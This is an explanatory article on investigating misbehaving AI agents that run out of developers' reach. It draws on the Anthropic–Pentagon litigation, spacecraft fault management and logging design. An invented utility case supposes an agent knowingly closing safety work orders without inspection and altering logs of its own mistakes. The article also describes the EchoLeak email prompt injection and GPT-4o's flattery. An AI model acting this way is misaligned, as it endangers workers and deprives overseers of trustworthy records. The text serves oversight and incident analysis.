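# Diagnosing misbehaving AI systems deployed where developers cannot inspect them

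## AI deployments that investigators cannot see into

Diagnosing a misbehaving AI system means finding out what it did, why, and what has to change before anyone relies on it again. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text. Many now work as agents, which means that besides writing answers, they use tools to search a database, run a program or change a record. Engineers who suspect misbehavior would normally examine the running model and review what it did. Often they cannot, because the system runs on a customer's servers, on a classified network or on a device, out of its developers' reach.

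In nearly every such case, the two organisations that matter are the provider, which developed and supplied the model, and the operator, usually the provider's customer, which runs it in its own setting. A model consists of weights, which are learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and study its internals, but receiving them does not give the operator an understanding of how they work. The provider learns what the operator's copy does only if someone reports back.

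### Two arrangements at the Pentagon

The clearest public account of such a deployment comes from a lawsuit. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has used versions of Anthropic's model Claude built for national security work. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22 with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that once Claude runs in the Department's classified environments, Anthropic cannot access the model or see how the Department uses it, and has no technical means to alter it or shut it down.

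Anthropic had a reason to stress that it could neither see nor stop the model. It had kept two limits in its contracts, against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing among other things that the limits gave Anthropic an "operational veto" over military missions. Anthropic defended the limits by arguing that an error by Claude in autonomous warfare could kill service members or civilians, and that current law does not account for what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans. But the limits were only contract terms, and a company without access to a model cannot veto its use. Anthropic's defence in court therefore relied partly on the same lack of visibility that would hamper an investigator.

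In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a parallel case on August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic lacks such access, so the claim does not rest only on the word of a litigant. She also noted that the government had backed away from its theory that Anthropic had a hidden way in. According to the order, Anthropic cannot view the Department's prompts, the requests that users or their software send to the model. A monitor in the government version gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company would patch a program. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, which the Department and outside cloud companies then test without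 Anthropic's supervision.

Anthropic still has some influence. It shapes each model up to the day of delivery. Its engineers could also work on a deployed copy if they hold security clearances, though according to Anthropic only the Department could let them in, and they would work under its oversight. The appeals court also considered later versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply to the kill-switch argument, that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Department will need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic's training determines how each of those behaves. A provider in this position can respond to a misbehaving copy by sending an engineer, if the operator invites one, or by sending a new model, but it cannot inspect the copy uninvited.

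Judge Lin struck down one designation, but on September 25 the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second, made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Claude may yet be removed from these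 networks, but another company that delivered a model on the same terms would be able to see just as little of it.

OpenAI chose a different design for its own agreement with the Department, which it announced on February 28, 2026, a day after the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field). OpenAI operates the "safety stack" around them, which includes classifiers, programs that sort a model's traffic and flag forbidden uses, and it can keep updating these classifiers. It also keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop".

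OpenAI's reasons concern enforcement. Its limits are much like Anthropic's, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It argued that other laboratories had relied too heavily on usage policies to protect their limits. A provider that hosts the model can check for itself whether the customer respects the limits. Keeping models off edge devices also helps with enforcement because, in OpenAI's view, fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. By this account, the Department accepted an arrangement that gives the provider more live control than the one it condemned, although OpenAI's contract also permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused.

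Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called the OpenAI safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in its order. However well they block misuse, safeguards that the provider runs produce evidence the provider can reach, which is an advantage when something goes wrong. The size of that advantage is hard to judge because OpenAI did not state whether it keeps records of the Department's sessions or which of its staff may read them. Its description, updated on March 2, 2026, also dates from the first days of the agreement, so it is evidence of what OpenAI planned, not of how the deployment has worked since.

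### Who holds the evidence

Of the four things an investigator would like to have, the weights come first because they make it possible to run the model again. The second is the transcript, the ordered record of a session's instructions, messages, written reasoning by the model, tool calls and their results. The third is the settings, which include the operator's standing instructions to the model, the tools it may use, and technical choices such as how much randomness goes into its answers. The fourth is the surroundings, which are whatever the model was working on and with, such as databases, files, other programs and people.

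Where a model runs and what happens to its records depend on the kind of deployment. On an isolated network, the operator has cut the system off from the internet, as the Pentagon does for classified work, and nothing leaves without permission. A company that runs a model on its own servers has the same control but usually has a connection through which it could send records out. A model on a device, such as a phone, a vehicle or a factory machine, may run offline for long periods and have little storage. In a cloud service that retains no data, the provider runs the model on its own machines but deletes each request and answer once the answer has been sent, usually because the customer has asked for confidentiality.

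| Deployment | Weights | Transcripts | Settings | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | A copy inside the network, with the operator or its hosting contractor; the provider keeps the original | Operator | Operator, or the contractor that installed the system | Operator |
| Customer's own servers | Operator and provider; anyone, if the provider published the weights | Operator, which can send them out if it chooses | Operator | Operator |
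| Device | A copy on each device, sometimes locked against its owner; the provider keeps the original | The device, if it stores them at all | Maker of the device or application, and partly the user | Owner of the device |
| Cloud service that retains no data | Provider | Only what the operator's own software saved | Divided: the operator sends its instructions, the provider controls how the model runs | Operator |

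These are the usual positions, but contracts can change them. Claude's deployment on the Pentagon's classified networks belongs in the top row, with partner companies' platforms between the provider and the operator. OpenAI's Pentagon deployment resembles the bottom row because OpenAI runs the model, but it is unclear what OpenAI retains.

In the cloud row, the provider runs the model and can inspect it, but may have no record of what happened. If the provider deleted the session and the operator's software saved only the final answer, the transcript no longer exists. An isolated network may be a better place for an investigation, because the evidence there still exists, though it is hard to reach. In every row, the systems around the model stay on the customer's side, so a provider with a perfect copy of the model may still not know what the database returned when the model went wrong.

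### Whether the investigator has the same model

Which methods are open to investigators depends above all on whether they can lay hands on the model that misbehaved.

Investigation is easiest for a provider that has an identical copy of the deployed model. A deployed model does not change by itself, so the two stay identical as long as nobody modifies either one. The provider can then build a replica, a copy of the whole deployed system with its model, settings, tools and data, and experiment on it freely. It can also use internal inspection, the study of a model's weights and of the activity inside it as it runs. However, having the same weights does not reproduce the rest of the system. A model that behaves well on the provider's test data may behave badly with the operator's instructions and a slow database, and the provider must get those details from the operator or guess them.

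Diagnosis is even harder if the customer has altered the model. Customers fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own examples to teach them the vocabulary of their trade, or compress the weights so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Either step changes the weights, so the provider's original is similar to the model that failed but not identical, and testing it can mislead investigators. The original may behave perfectly because the alteration caused the trouble, or it may show a fault that the alteration happened to remove. Investigators need the altered weights or, failing that, the data and procedure that produced them, so that they can repeat the alteration.

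Some investigators have no access to a model's weights and can only query it. Regulators and outside auditors are often in this position, as is the operator of a cloud service, which bears the consequences of a failure but does not own the model. They are limited to black-box investigation, which uses only the model's inputs, outputs and surroundings. They can repeat a question many times or vary its wording, but they cannot use tools that read the model's internal activity. They also depend on the provider to keep the model available. A provider may retire a version or put a new one behind the same name, and investigators can then no longer query the system that failed.

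### What spacecraft engineers can lend

Diagnosing an AI system on a closed network is like diagnosing a space probe after launch. In both cases, investigators work from a partial record, cannot inspect the system itself, and may do harm by sending the wrong correction. Engineers judge a probe's condition from telemetry, the measurements and records that a remote system keeps or sends for this purpose. If something goes badly wrong, the probe may enter safe mode, a reduced and predictable state that it holds until people have worked out the cause.

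NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), an unapproved draft that gathers practice from across the agency, defines an anomaly as "the unexpected performance of intended function" and a failure as the unacceptable performance of that function. A fault is a physical or logical cause that explains a failure. People use the three terms interchangeably in everyday speech, which can cause confusion, because an operator who calls the provider can report a failure but does not yet know the fault that caused it.

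The terms for the work itself are also distinct. Detection is determining that something unexpected has occurred. Isolation narrows down the possible locations of the cause to the level of detail engineers need. Diagnosis covers both the possible locations and the possible causes. Recovery restores the functions the system needs to meet its goals, which in NASA's definition can include goals that people redefined after the failure. The root cause is the first fault or environmental cause in the chain of events that explains the failure, so it may lie outside the system.

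A small episode from the California case illustrates these terms, though the AI system involved was not isolated. The failure was that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The fault, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was that the agency was using the general commercial model instead of a version tailored for government. Anthropic and its partners recovered the function by enabling use of the model in a way that suited the agency's work. Nobody had sabotaged anything, and the model was doing what its provider had trained it to do, so a search for a defect in the weights would have been the wrong place to start.

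Two practices from spacecraft engineering carry over well to AI deployments that investigators cannot see into. NASA advises engineers to develop fault management alongside the rest of the system, because they cannot add it properly afterwards, and to design flight systems, ground systems and operations together. NASA also lists power generation and distribution grids among the critical systems that need the same discipline.

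Diagnosing a language model differs from diagnosing a spacecraft because a spacecraft's designers have its full specification. They know what each component should do and can compare telemetry with what the design predicts. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody wrote a specification for them. The provider knows how it trained the model and how the model scored on tests, so it can forecast typical behaviour, but it has no list of parts to check one by one. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that term describes language models in general fairly well. Investigators can therefore easily trace a fault to "the model" or "the database", but tracing it further is much harder.

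A spacecraft's designers operate it or work on the same project as the people who do. They receive telemetry routinely and can command the craft to send more. An AI provider has to ask another organisation for data, and that organisation may have secrets to protect, may fear a lawsuit, and may have no legal duty to share what it holds. NASA's advice to design everything together depends on someone having authority over all the parts, and nobody had that authority in the case of Anthropic and the Department.

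### An invented case: the utility's closed work orders

The following case is invented, because the best documented investigations of AI misbehaviour so far concern tests in 2026 rather than systems in customers' hands. An electricity utility runs a maintenance-planning agent on an isolated network. The agent reads work orders, looks up inspection records, schedules crews and closes orders when the work is complete. Some orders are safety work orders, such as one to repair a damaged earthing connection at a substation. Under the utility's rules, nobody may close a safety work order until an inspector has filed a record that the repair is sound.

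Internal auditors then compare the work orders the agent closed with the inspection records across 2,000 sessions. A session is one run of the agent, from its instructions to the end of the task. In 14 sessions, the agent closed safety work orders that have no inspection record.

The behaviour occurred in 0.7 per cent of sessions, or about one in 143, which makes it easy to miss. If it occurs at random, an engineer who watched 100 sessions would have roughly an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The audit found it only by checking every closure against a second set of records, and would have missed misconduct that left those records in order.

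In NASA's terms, the utility has detected a failure but does not yet know anything about the fault that caused it. The inspection database may have timed out, and the agent may have mistaken an empty reply for a clean one. The standing instructions may set a Friday deadline for clearing the backlog but give too little guidance on missing records. Inspectors may have inspected the equipment but filed the record under the wrong number, in which case the agent still broke the rule but the equipment is safe. Or the model may have seen that there was no record, understood that the utility required one, and closed the order anyway.

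The last possibility differs in kind from the others. A harmful act is misalignment, rather than a mistake, if the model knew that the act went against what its users intended. The remedy depends on which it was, since a better error message from the database may prevent a mistake but would do little about a model that disregards a rule it has understood. The two are also difficult to tell apart from outside. The best clue may be the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, if the utility has kept it and it accurately reflects what the model was doing.

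The utility has a copy of the weights, whatever transcripts its software saved, the settings and the database. Its electrical engineers understand earthing connections, but nobody there understands language models. The provider has language model experts and the original weights, but no connection to the network. A contractor installed the system and adapted it to the utility's terminology. The provider does not know whether the contractor changed the weights or only wrote new instructions, so it cannot yet say whether the model in its laboratory is the one that closed the orders.

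## What to record before the system is deployed

The utility in the invented case has 14 sessions to explain, and its chances of explaining them depend on what the agent's software saved at the time. If the software kept only the closed work orders, nobody can recover what the inspection database sent back or what the model wrote before it acted. Running the agent again may show what it tends to do, but it will not recover a lost reply. The operator and the provider therefore have to choose what to record before deployment, without knowing which failure the records will have to explain. Spacecraft engineers have long faced the same choice, and a Mars mission in 1999 showed them the consequences of leaving a gap in the records.

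### The silent descent of Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999, and it reached Mars on December 3. Before entering the atmosphere, the spacecraft turned to its entry angle, which pointed its antenna away from Earth and cut off the signal, as planned. Engineers expected a touchdown 12 minutes later and a first transmission from the surface 24 minutes after that, but they never heard from the lander again. It had sent nothing on the way down because the project team had decided against descent telemetry.

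The decision to omit telemetry followed from the budget. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission, and it ruled out spending on anything that did not directly contribute to a safe landing. Senior managers at NASA headquarters and at JPL, the laboratory in charge of the mission, agreed. The board called the omission "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one". Telemetry would probably not have saved this lander, but it would have helped the next ones. An operator that pays for an AI agent's logs is in a similar position, because much of the benefit goes to the provider and to other customers running the same model.

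Investigators had no descent data, so they looked for other evidence. A spacecraft in orbit photographed more than 300 square kilometres of the landing area, but the lander would have filled one or two pixels in the images, and the search found nothing conclusive. Stanford University reported a faint signal, which later analysis traced to the university's own receiver. Seven review teams spent January and February 2000 examining possible causes of failure, from the terrain to the flight software.

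The board found a probable cause, though it had not expected to. The lander's legs probably produced brief false touchdown signals when they unfolded during the descent, and the software responded by shutting down the engines. Hayden and Tumer (2005), in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, put the shutdown at 40 metres above the surface and suggest that a check against the altimeter could have prevented it.

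Investigators reconstructed all of this from the design and from tests on the ground. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, which reproduces testimony to Congress, reports that extensive tests support the explanation, but that nobody can know whether the lander reached the final stage of its descent. The JPL Special Review Board had little doubt about the cause but could not rule out the alternatives. The board found four plausible failures but no probable cause for the loss of Deep Space 2, two small probes that travelled with the lander and also vanished. It had less evidence to work with there because engineers had never put a complete, powered probe through an impact test.

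Uncertainty about the cause also made the repairs more extensive. The board recommended changes to the propulsion, software, structure and radar of the lander planned for 2001, since a weakness in any of them might have contributed to the earlier failure. Its main recommendation was to add descent telemetry. Similarly, a provider that cannot tell a faulty database from a disobedient model has to work on both and may never learn which one was responsible.

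### Working backwards from the faults

Engineers design telemetry by listing the ways a system could fail, working out how each failure would look to someone monitoring remotely, and adding a measurement wherever two failures that need different fixes would look the same.

Engineers usually list possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis. For each component, they write down its function, the ways it could fail and the possible causes. They then trace the effects on the component, its subsystem and the mission, and rate the severity. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Parker Solar Probe team extended the method. This NASA spacecraft flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and is out of contact during many of its closest passes, so it has to handle faults alone.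 The team added columns for whether the spacecraft or people on the ground could detect each failure, how soon, and what either could do about it. It then worked backwards from harmful effects to look for causes missing from the list. Finally, it based the planned responses on the symptoms it expected to see in telemetry.

The analysis usually examines one component at a time, so it misses failures that occur in combination, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. At the utility, a slow database and a Friday deadline might each be harmless but together lead the agent to close an order early. An analyst who listed the database and the instructions in separate rows would miss this.

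Besides regular measurements, a spacecraft keeps a log of events, such as commands, restarts and readings that cross a limit. Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite that Hayden and Tumer use as an example, had graded limits on its battery charge. If the charge fell below 85 per cent, the software issued an event message, and between 70 and 30 per cent it started a stored sequence of commands to protect the power supply. The message let engineers see trouble developing before the satellite reacted to it.

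Under NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), engineers should be able to identify a power-on reset unambiguously in the telemetry, because an unexpected one may indicate a serious problem. Long-running AI agents have a rough equivalent: when a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the software around the model often deletes or summarises earlier messages. Unless the log marks when this happens, an investigator may conclude that the model ignored a rule that was no longer in its input.

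The Goddard rules are stricter about critical events, such as separation from the rocket or the first firing of thrusters. Where possible, operators should receive telemetry in real time or near real time. Otherwise the spacecraft should record data often enough for engineers to understand the event fully. The 2009 edition required continuous telemetry throughout such events, while the current one makes allowance for planetary missions, whose signals take too long to arrive. A critical event for an AI agent would be any action that people cannot easily undo, such as closing a safety work order, paying an invoice or deleting a file.

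A recorder on board Mars Polar Lander would have been lost with the spacecraft, so storage alone would not have been enough. Hayden and Tumer report that JPL transmits critical data while also storing it on board, so that the only copy is not lost if power or communications are interrupted. JPL also requires sampling fast enough for engineers to reconstruct an anomaly.

A system that cannot record at that rate all the time can still do so around a fault. It continuously writes detailed data into a small memory, overwriting the oldest entries. When an alarm goes off, it saves what the memory holds and keeps recording in detail for a while, so investigators get the minutes before the alarm as well as those after it. Tracing the order in which software runs can be just as useful. Mars Pathfinder's engineers used a trace tool to help reproduce a fault on a copy of the spacecraft.

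Engineers can list how the parts of an AI deployment that people designed, such as a database, a network connection or a set of instructions, might fail. No such list will be complete for the model itself, so it is safer to record all its inputs and outputs than to choose a few measurements in advance.

### Records that separate one cause from another

The most detailed published proposal for what to keep comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes, from the practices of an organisation down to one person's slip. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

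- System factors come from how people built the agent, and include its training, its system prompt (the standing instructions) and its scaffolding, which is the program code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound choice incorrectly. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

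Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. User requests, outside information and tool details can reveal causes in the context, while change logs and scaffolding records can reveal causes in the system. The model's written reasoning and actions can point to causes of all three kinds, so the transcript is the most valuable record if an operator can keep only one. The other records are still needed to supplement it, because the written reasoning may be inaccurate.

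The table below adapts the proposal to an agent that a customer runs itself, using the utility as the example. Links between agents have their own row because one agent may start others to do part of its work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that each sub-agent is another place where things can go wrong, and that methods for determining when an agent has created one are lacking.

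| Record | What to save | What it helps to tell apart at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Instructions, messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results, in order and with times | A model that overlooked the missing inspection record, and one that noticed it and closed the order anyway |
| Model and settings identifiers | A digital fingerprint of the weights, software versions, the randomness setting and the random seed | A fault in the provider's model, and one that the contractor introduced by changing the weights |
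| System prompt | The exact text in force, and the date and author of every change | An unclear instruction about the Friday deadline, and a clear rule that the model disregarded |
| Tool versions and results | The version of each tool, its raw reply and any error code | A database that timed out, and one that correctly reported no record |
| File-system snapshots | The files and database entries the agent could reach, before and after the session | An inspection that somebody filed late or under the wrong number, and one that never took place |
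| Permissions | The accounts the agent used, and what each could read or change | A closure by the agent, and one by an employee using the same account |
| Links between agents | Which agent started which, and the messages they exchanged | An error by this agent, and a false report that it received from another |

The raw reply in the fourth row needs particular care because the scaffolding can change a reply before the model sees it. For example, the inspection database might time out and return an error, which the scaffolding turns into an empty list before passing it to the model. In a transcript of what the model saw, this would look the same as a truthful answer that no record exists. To find the fault, investigators need both the reply as it left the database and the version that reached the model. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to log each component's inputs and outputs separately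 for this reason. They also want details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, since the state may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

A single record can redirect an inquiry. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to the company, somebody had modified the system prompt. An investigator who had only the conversations might have suspected the training data, but a dated copy of the prompt would have quickly revealed the change.

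In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. In such a case, a change log shows investigators which changes might be responsible, though they still have to test them.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows how missing records can limit a diagnosis. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts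 and the model's reasoning, none of which Microsoft's public advisories included.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report can contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and non-sensitive settings. Whoever made the complete logs should keep them for a default period, and for longer if an incident needs more work or the agent does risky jobs. They cite Anthropic as an example of current practice. In 2025 it kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days would be too short for the utility if its auditors check closures once a quarter.

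The proposal is a list supported by argument, and its one worked case uses public information, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works with full records. It also divides the work between developers and deployers, but on an isolated network nearly everything in the table above becomes the operator's job.

### What the records weigh

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose that each of the utility's sessions runs to 150,000 tokens, and that the software stores each token as a 4-byte number. One session then takes 600,000 bytes, or 0.6 megabytes, and all 2,000 sessions take

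2,000 × 150,000 × 4 bytes = 1.2 gigabytes.

If each token is stored once, at 4 bytes a token, the logs for all 2,000 sessions fit on a cheap memory stick. Real logs are larger because they also carry times, labels and error codes, and because some software saves the model's whole input again at every step. If a session has 100 steps and the input averages 75,000 tokens, those repeated inputs take 30 megabytes a session, or 60 gigabytes for all 2,000, which is still a small part of an ordinary disk. Logs can also record the probability the model gave to each token it chose, which takes another 4 bytes per chosen token and can help investigators check later whether a replica matches the original.

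The model's activations are much bigger. These are the numbers that pass through the model as it processes text, and they are what many interpretability tools study. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes a number. Each token then needs about 1.3 megabytes, and one session needs

150,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 197 gigabytes.

Storing the activations from all 2,000 sessions would take about 393 terabytes, roughly 330,000 times as much as the transcripts. One session's activations would take more space than the model itself, since a model of this shape has around 70 billion weights, or 140 gigabytes at the same precision. These activation totals count only one set of numbers per layer, so a complete record of the model's internal activity would be larger.

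An operator can therefore routinely keep every transcript but not every activation. It seldom needs to store activations, because anyone with the exact weights can recompute them by feeding the saved tokens back through the model, with small numerical differences if the hardware or software has changed. This works only if somebody kept the weights and the log contains the exact tokens in order, including the system prompt and any text that the scaffolding inserted. Deleting an old model version to free 140 gigabytes could make every transcript it produced much less useful.

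It is harder to plan storage for snapshots, because their size depends on what the agent can access. Copying the utility's whole inspection database before and after each session would be wasteful. Saving only the entries that changed and those the agent read would usually be enough to reconstruct what it saw.

### Keeping, sending and waiting for a trigger

Since transcripts take so little space, an agent on a server should store them in full locally by default. This keeps the evidence complete and sends nothing outside the operator's network. But a fire, a failed disk or a clean reinstallation may destroy the only copy, so a second machine should hold another. Local storage also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the transcripts. Even with complete transcripts, the utility would have needed its audit to find the 14 sessions.

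Short status messages can reach people sooner than transcripts. A 200-byte message might contain the session number, the model version, and counts of tool calls, errors, and closed orders. Messages for 2,000 sessions would total 400 kilobytes, 1/3,000 the size of the transcripts, and the operator of an isolated network may be more willing to release them. A fixed list of numbers is easier to approve than free text because a security officer can check every field.

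Status messages are limited to fields that somebody chose in advance. In the 14 sessions, the agent would have reported that it had closed its orders without errors, just as it did in healthy sessions. Only a field counting orders closed without an inspection record would have shown the difference, and a utility that had thought of that field could have blocked those closures.

Capture triggered by events lies between the two. The software keeps a brief record of most sessions and saves much more when a specified event occurs, such as a database timeout or the closure of a safety order. It might even save activations for a short stretch. For the model described above, saving them for the 2,000 tokens before a closure would take about 2.6 gigabytes. But triggers miss failures that nobody foresaw, and the detailed data may be gone by the time an audit finds one. Triggers also leave investigators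 with too few ordinary sessions for comparison. Keeping a random 1 per cent of sessions would supply 20 of those, but with only about a 13 per cent chance of including any of the 14 bad ones.

Devices may have to combine all three. A vehicle or factory machine with a slow or occasional connection can keep recent sessions in full, overwrite the oldest, and protect any that match a trigger. It can send status messages whenever it connects and upload protected sessions when it has a better connection. This fails if the device stays offline long enough to fill its storage, or if its owner resets it after a fault, which is often the first thing people try. The device should therefore store protected sessions where an ordinary reset does not erase them.

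### Logs that people can trust and are willing to share

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the records. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which the software stores each entry with a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

Chaining does not stop someone who controls the whole log from rewriting it and recomputing every hash. The operator can prevent this by regularly giving the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor or the provider. A hash is usually 32 bytes and does not reveal the log's contents, so even a classified site might agree to release one. Someone can still tamper with entries made since the last release, and a chain cannot show that the software recorded everything or recorded it accurately.

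A second, separate record is therefore worth having. During ground tests, Goddard Space Flight Center wants test equipment to capture a few basic readings independently of the spacecraft's own telemetry system. At the utility, the database server can keep its own log of every request and reply. The agent should not have permission to change either log, since an agent that can edit files may, deliberately or by accident, alter the evidence of its own mistakes.

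Complete logs may contain personal data, trade secrets or, on a defence network, classified information. Operators can instead share summaries, such as counts of each type of task and error, or descriptions that another model writes after removing names. Chan and colleagues see such trade-offs in every measure that makes agents more visible, and warn that collecting the data could concentrate power among those who hold it.

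A summary is useful for noticing that something has changed, but poor for finding out why. Fourteen closures in 2,000 sessions may not be visible in an average, and a model that writes summaries can leave out the detail that matters or repeat the agent's account of what it did. The operator should keep the original record and include an identifier in the summary so that an investigator can ask for the right session.

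Shared standards would make all this easier, but they do not yet guarantee a usable record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published common names for details such as the model requested, the model that answered and the number of tokens. Its 2025 conventions made the text of prompts and answers optional, so a log could comply without containing a transcript. Ezell and colleagues found that the main public databases of AI incidents in 2025 relied on news reports and voluntary submissions and lacked the logs needed for diagnosis. A draft European code of practice that year called for root-cause analysis without specifying what information it should use.

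Operators can test whether their records are good enough before deployment. After the loss of Mars Polar Lander, the JPL Special Review Board recommended fault injection, in which engineers cause faults on purpose to look for hidden flaws. The utility could use the same method to test its logs. One engineer would make the inspection database time out in one trial session and remove an inspection record in another. A colleague would then try to work out from the logs alone which session had which fault. If the colleague cannot tell the sessions apart, the log needs another field, which is much easier to add before the contractor seals the network than after an audit has found 14 closures that nobody can explain.

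## Stopping a misbehaving system without losing the evidence

The utility's auditors have found 14 safety work orders that the agent closed without an inspection record, and the agent may be closing more. If the utility leaves the agent running while people study the logs, a crew could rely on a repair that nobody has checked. But switching off the server may erase temporary files and unfinished sessions, along with clues to the cause. Spacecraft engineers prepare for this conflict by designing a safe mode, in which a faulty spacecraft stops most of its activity but keeps its records and can still receive commands.

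### How a spacecraft enters and leaves safe mode

Spacecraft software compares measurements, such as temperature and voltage, with preset limits. One bad reading often isn't enough to trigger a response. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes "persistence filters", which count consecutive bad readings and trigger a response only if the fault lasts. This prevents a momentary glitch from interrupting the mission but delays the response to a real fault. Where a false alarm could do serious damage, for instance by cancelling a critical manoeuvre, JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) calls for two independent detections before the software acts.

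Once triggered, the software ends the stored sequence of commands and switches off the science instruments and everything else the spacecraft can do without. It turns the spacecraft to an angle that keeps temperatures within limits and changes to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but needs little pointing. The spacecraft must protect its hardware, keep receiving commands and keep sending telemetry, and JPL prioritizes them in that order if it cannot do all three.

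Spacecraft have separate responses for losing power and losing the command link, because safe mode needs power to run and is of little use if the spacecraft can't be commanded. Morgan gives the example of Cassini, a spacecraft sent to Saturn with three generators. If one short-circuited, the power system would disconnect all three, switch off nonessential equipment, restore the voltage and restart the essential units, quickly enough for critical memories to keep their contents. The main computer would then reconnect the healthy generators and enter safe mode.

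Cassini carried a timer that counted down over several days and restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If the timer reached zero, the software treated this as a receiver failure. It would put the spacecraft into safe mode, wait 15 hours for engineers to make contact, and then swap radio parts in stages, pausing five to seven hours between stages, until a command got through.

JPL expects a spacecraft to be able to stay in its safe state for about two weeks while people work out what happened. The software may repair an urgent fault by itself, but it does not restart a non-critical sequence that it has cancelled, and people on the ground always decide when to return to normal operations. Diagnosis can mean comparing hundreds of telemetry items with old data and design documents. Designers do not usually require the onboard software to protect against design errors, operator mistakes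 or sabotage. A monitor can detect low voltage without being able to tell whether a short circuit or a badly written command caused it, and if the software resumed the old plan, it might run the same bad command again.

JPL's rules also protect the evidence. The spacecraft should record engineering data before, during and after a response, and the response must not overwrite diagnostic data. Enough data must survive for engineers to reconstruct the order of events.

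### Spirit's repeated restarts

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on January 4, 2004, and had no serious trouble until January 21. Reeves and Neilson, who had led the work on the rovers' flight software and fault protection, describe what followed in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit's signal stopped 14 minutes early that morning, and the team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. The rover later answered a command to send a "beep", a short signal that carries no data, but then missed two scheduled transmissions. The second should have gone to an orbiter through a separate radio whose antenna needed no pointing, so the engineers dropped their theory that the main antenna was pointing the wrong way.

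On the second day, an orbiter received two minutes and 20 seconds of filler code from the Spirit rover. Spirit had woken on time and turned on its radio, but no data had reached the radio. That afternoon it responded to a command sent at 7.8125 bits per second, a rate its software selected only after a major fault. The team could not explain what had changed since the day before.

Real telemetry arrived on the third day. The first packet was garbled, and the next transmission repeated the same data. Then a full transmission showed that the computer had restarted many times. The software forced a restart whenever it found a severe error. If it found the error while starting up, it waited 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 minutes before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. The designers had built in these delays so that people could step in. The full transmission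 got through because it fell within one of the hour-long gaps.

The telemetry also explained the change in data rate that had puzzled the team. Each unexpected restart erased the software's record of the main antenna's position. When the rover next tried to use that antenna, it could not point it, so the fault protection switched to the emergency rate.

The rover had not been shutting down at night, so its battery was low and its electronics were warm. Engineers sent a command to shut down and, 50 minutes later, a command to beep. They received the beep, so they knew the shutdown had failed.

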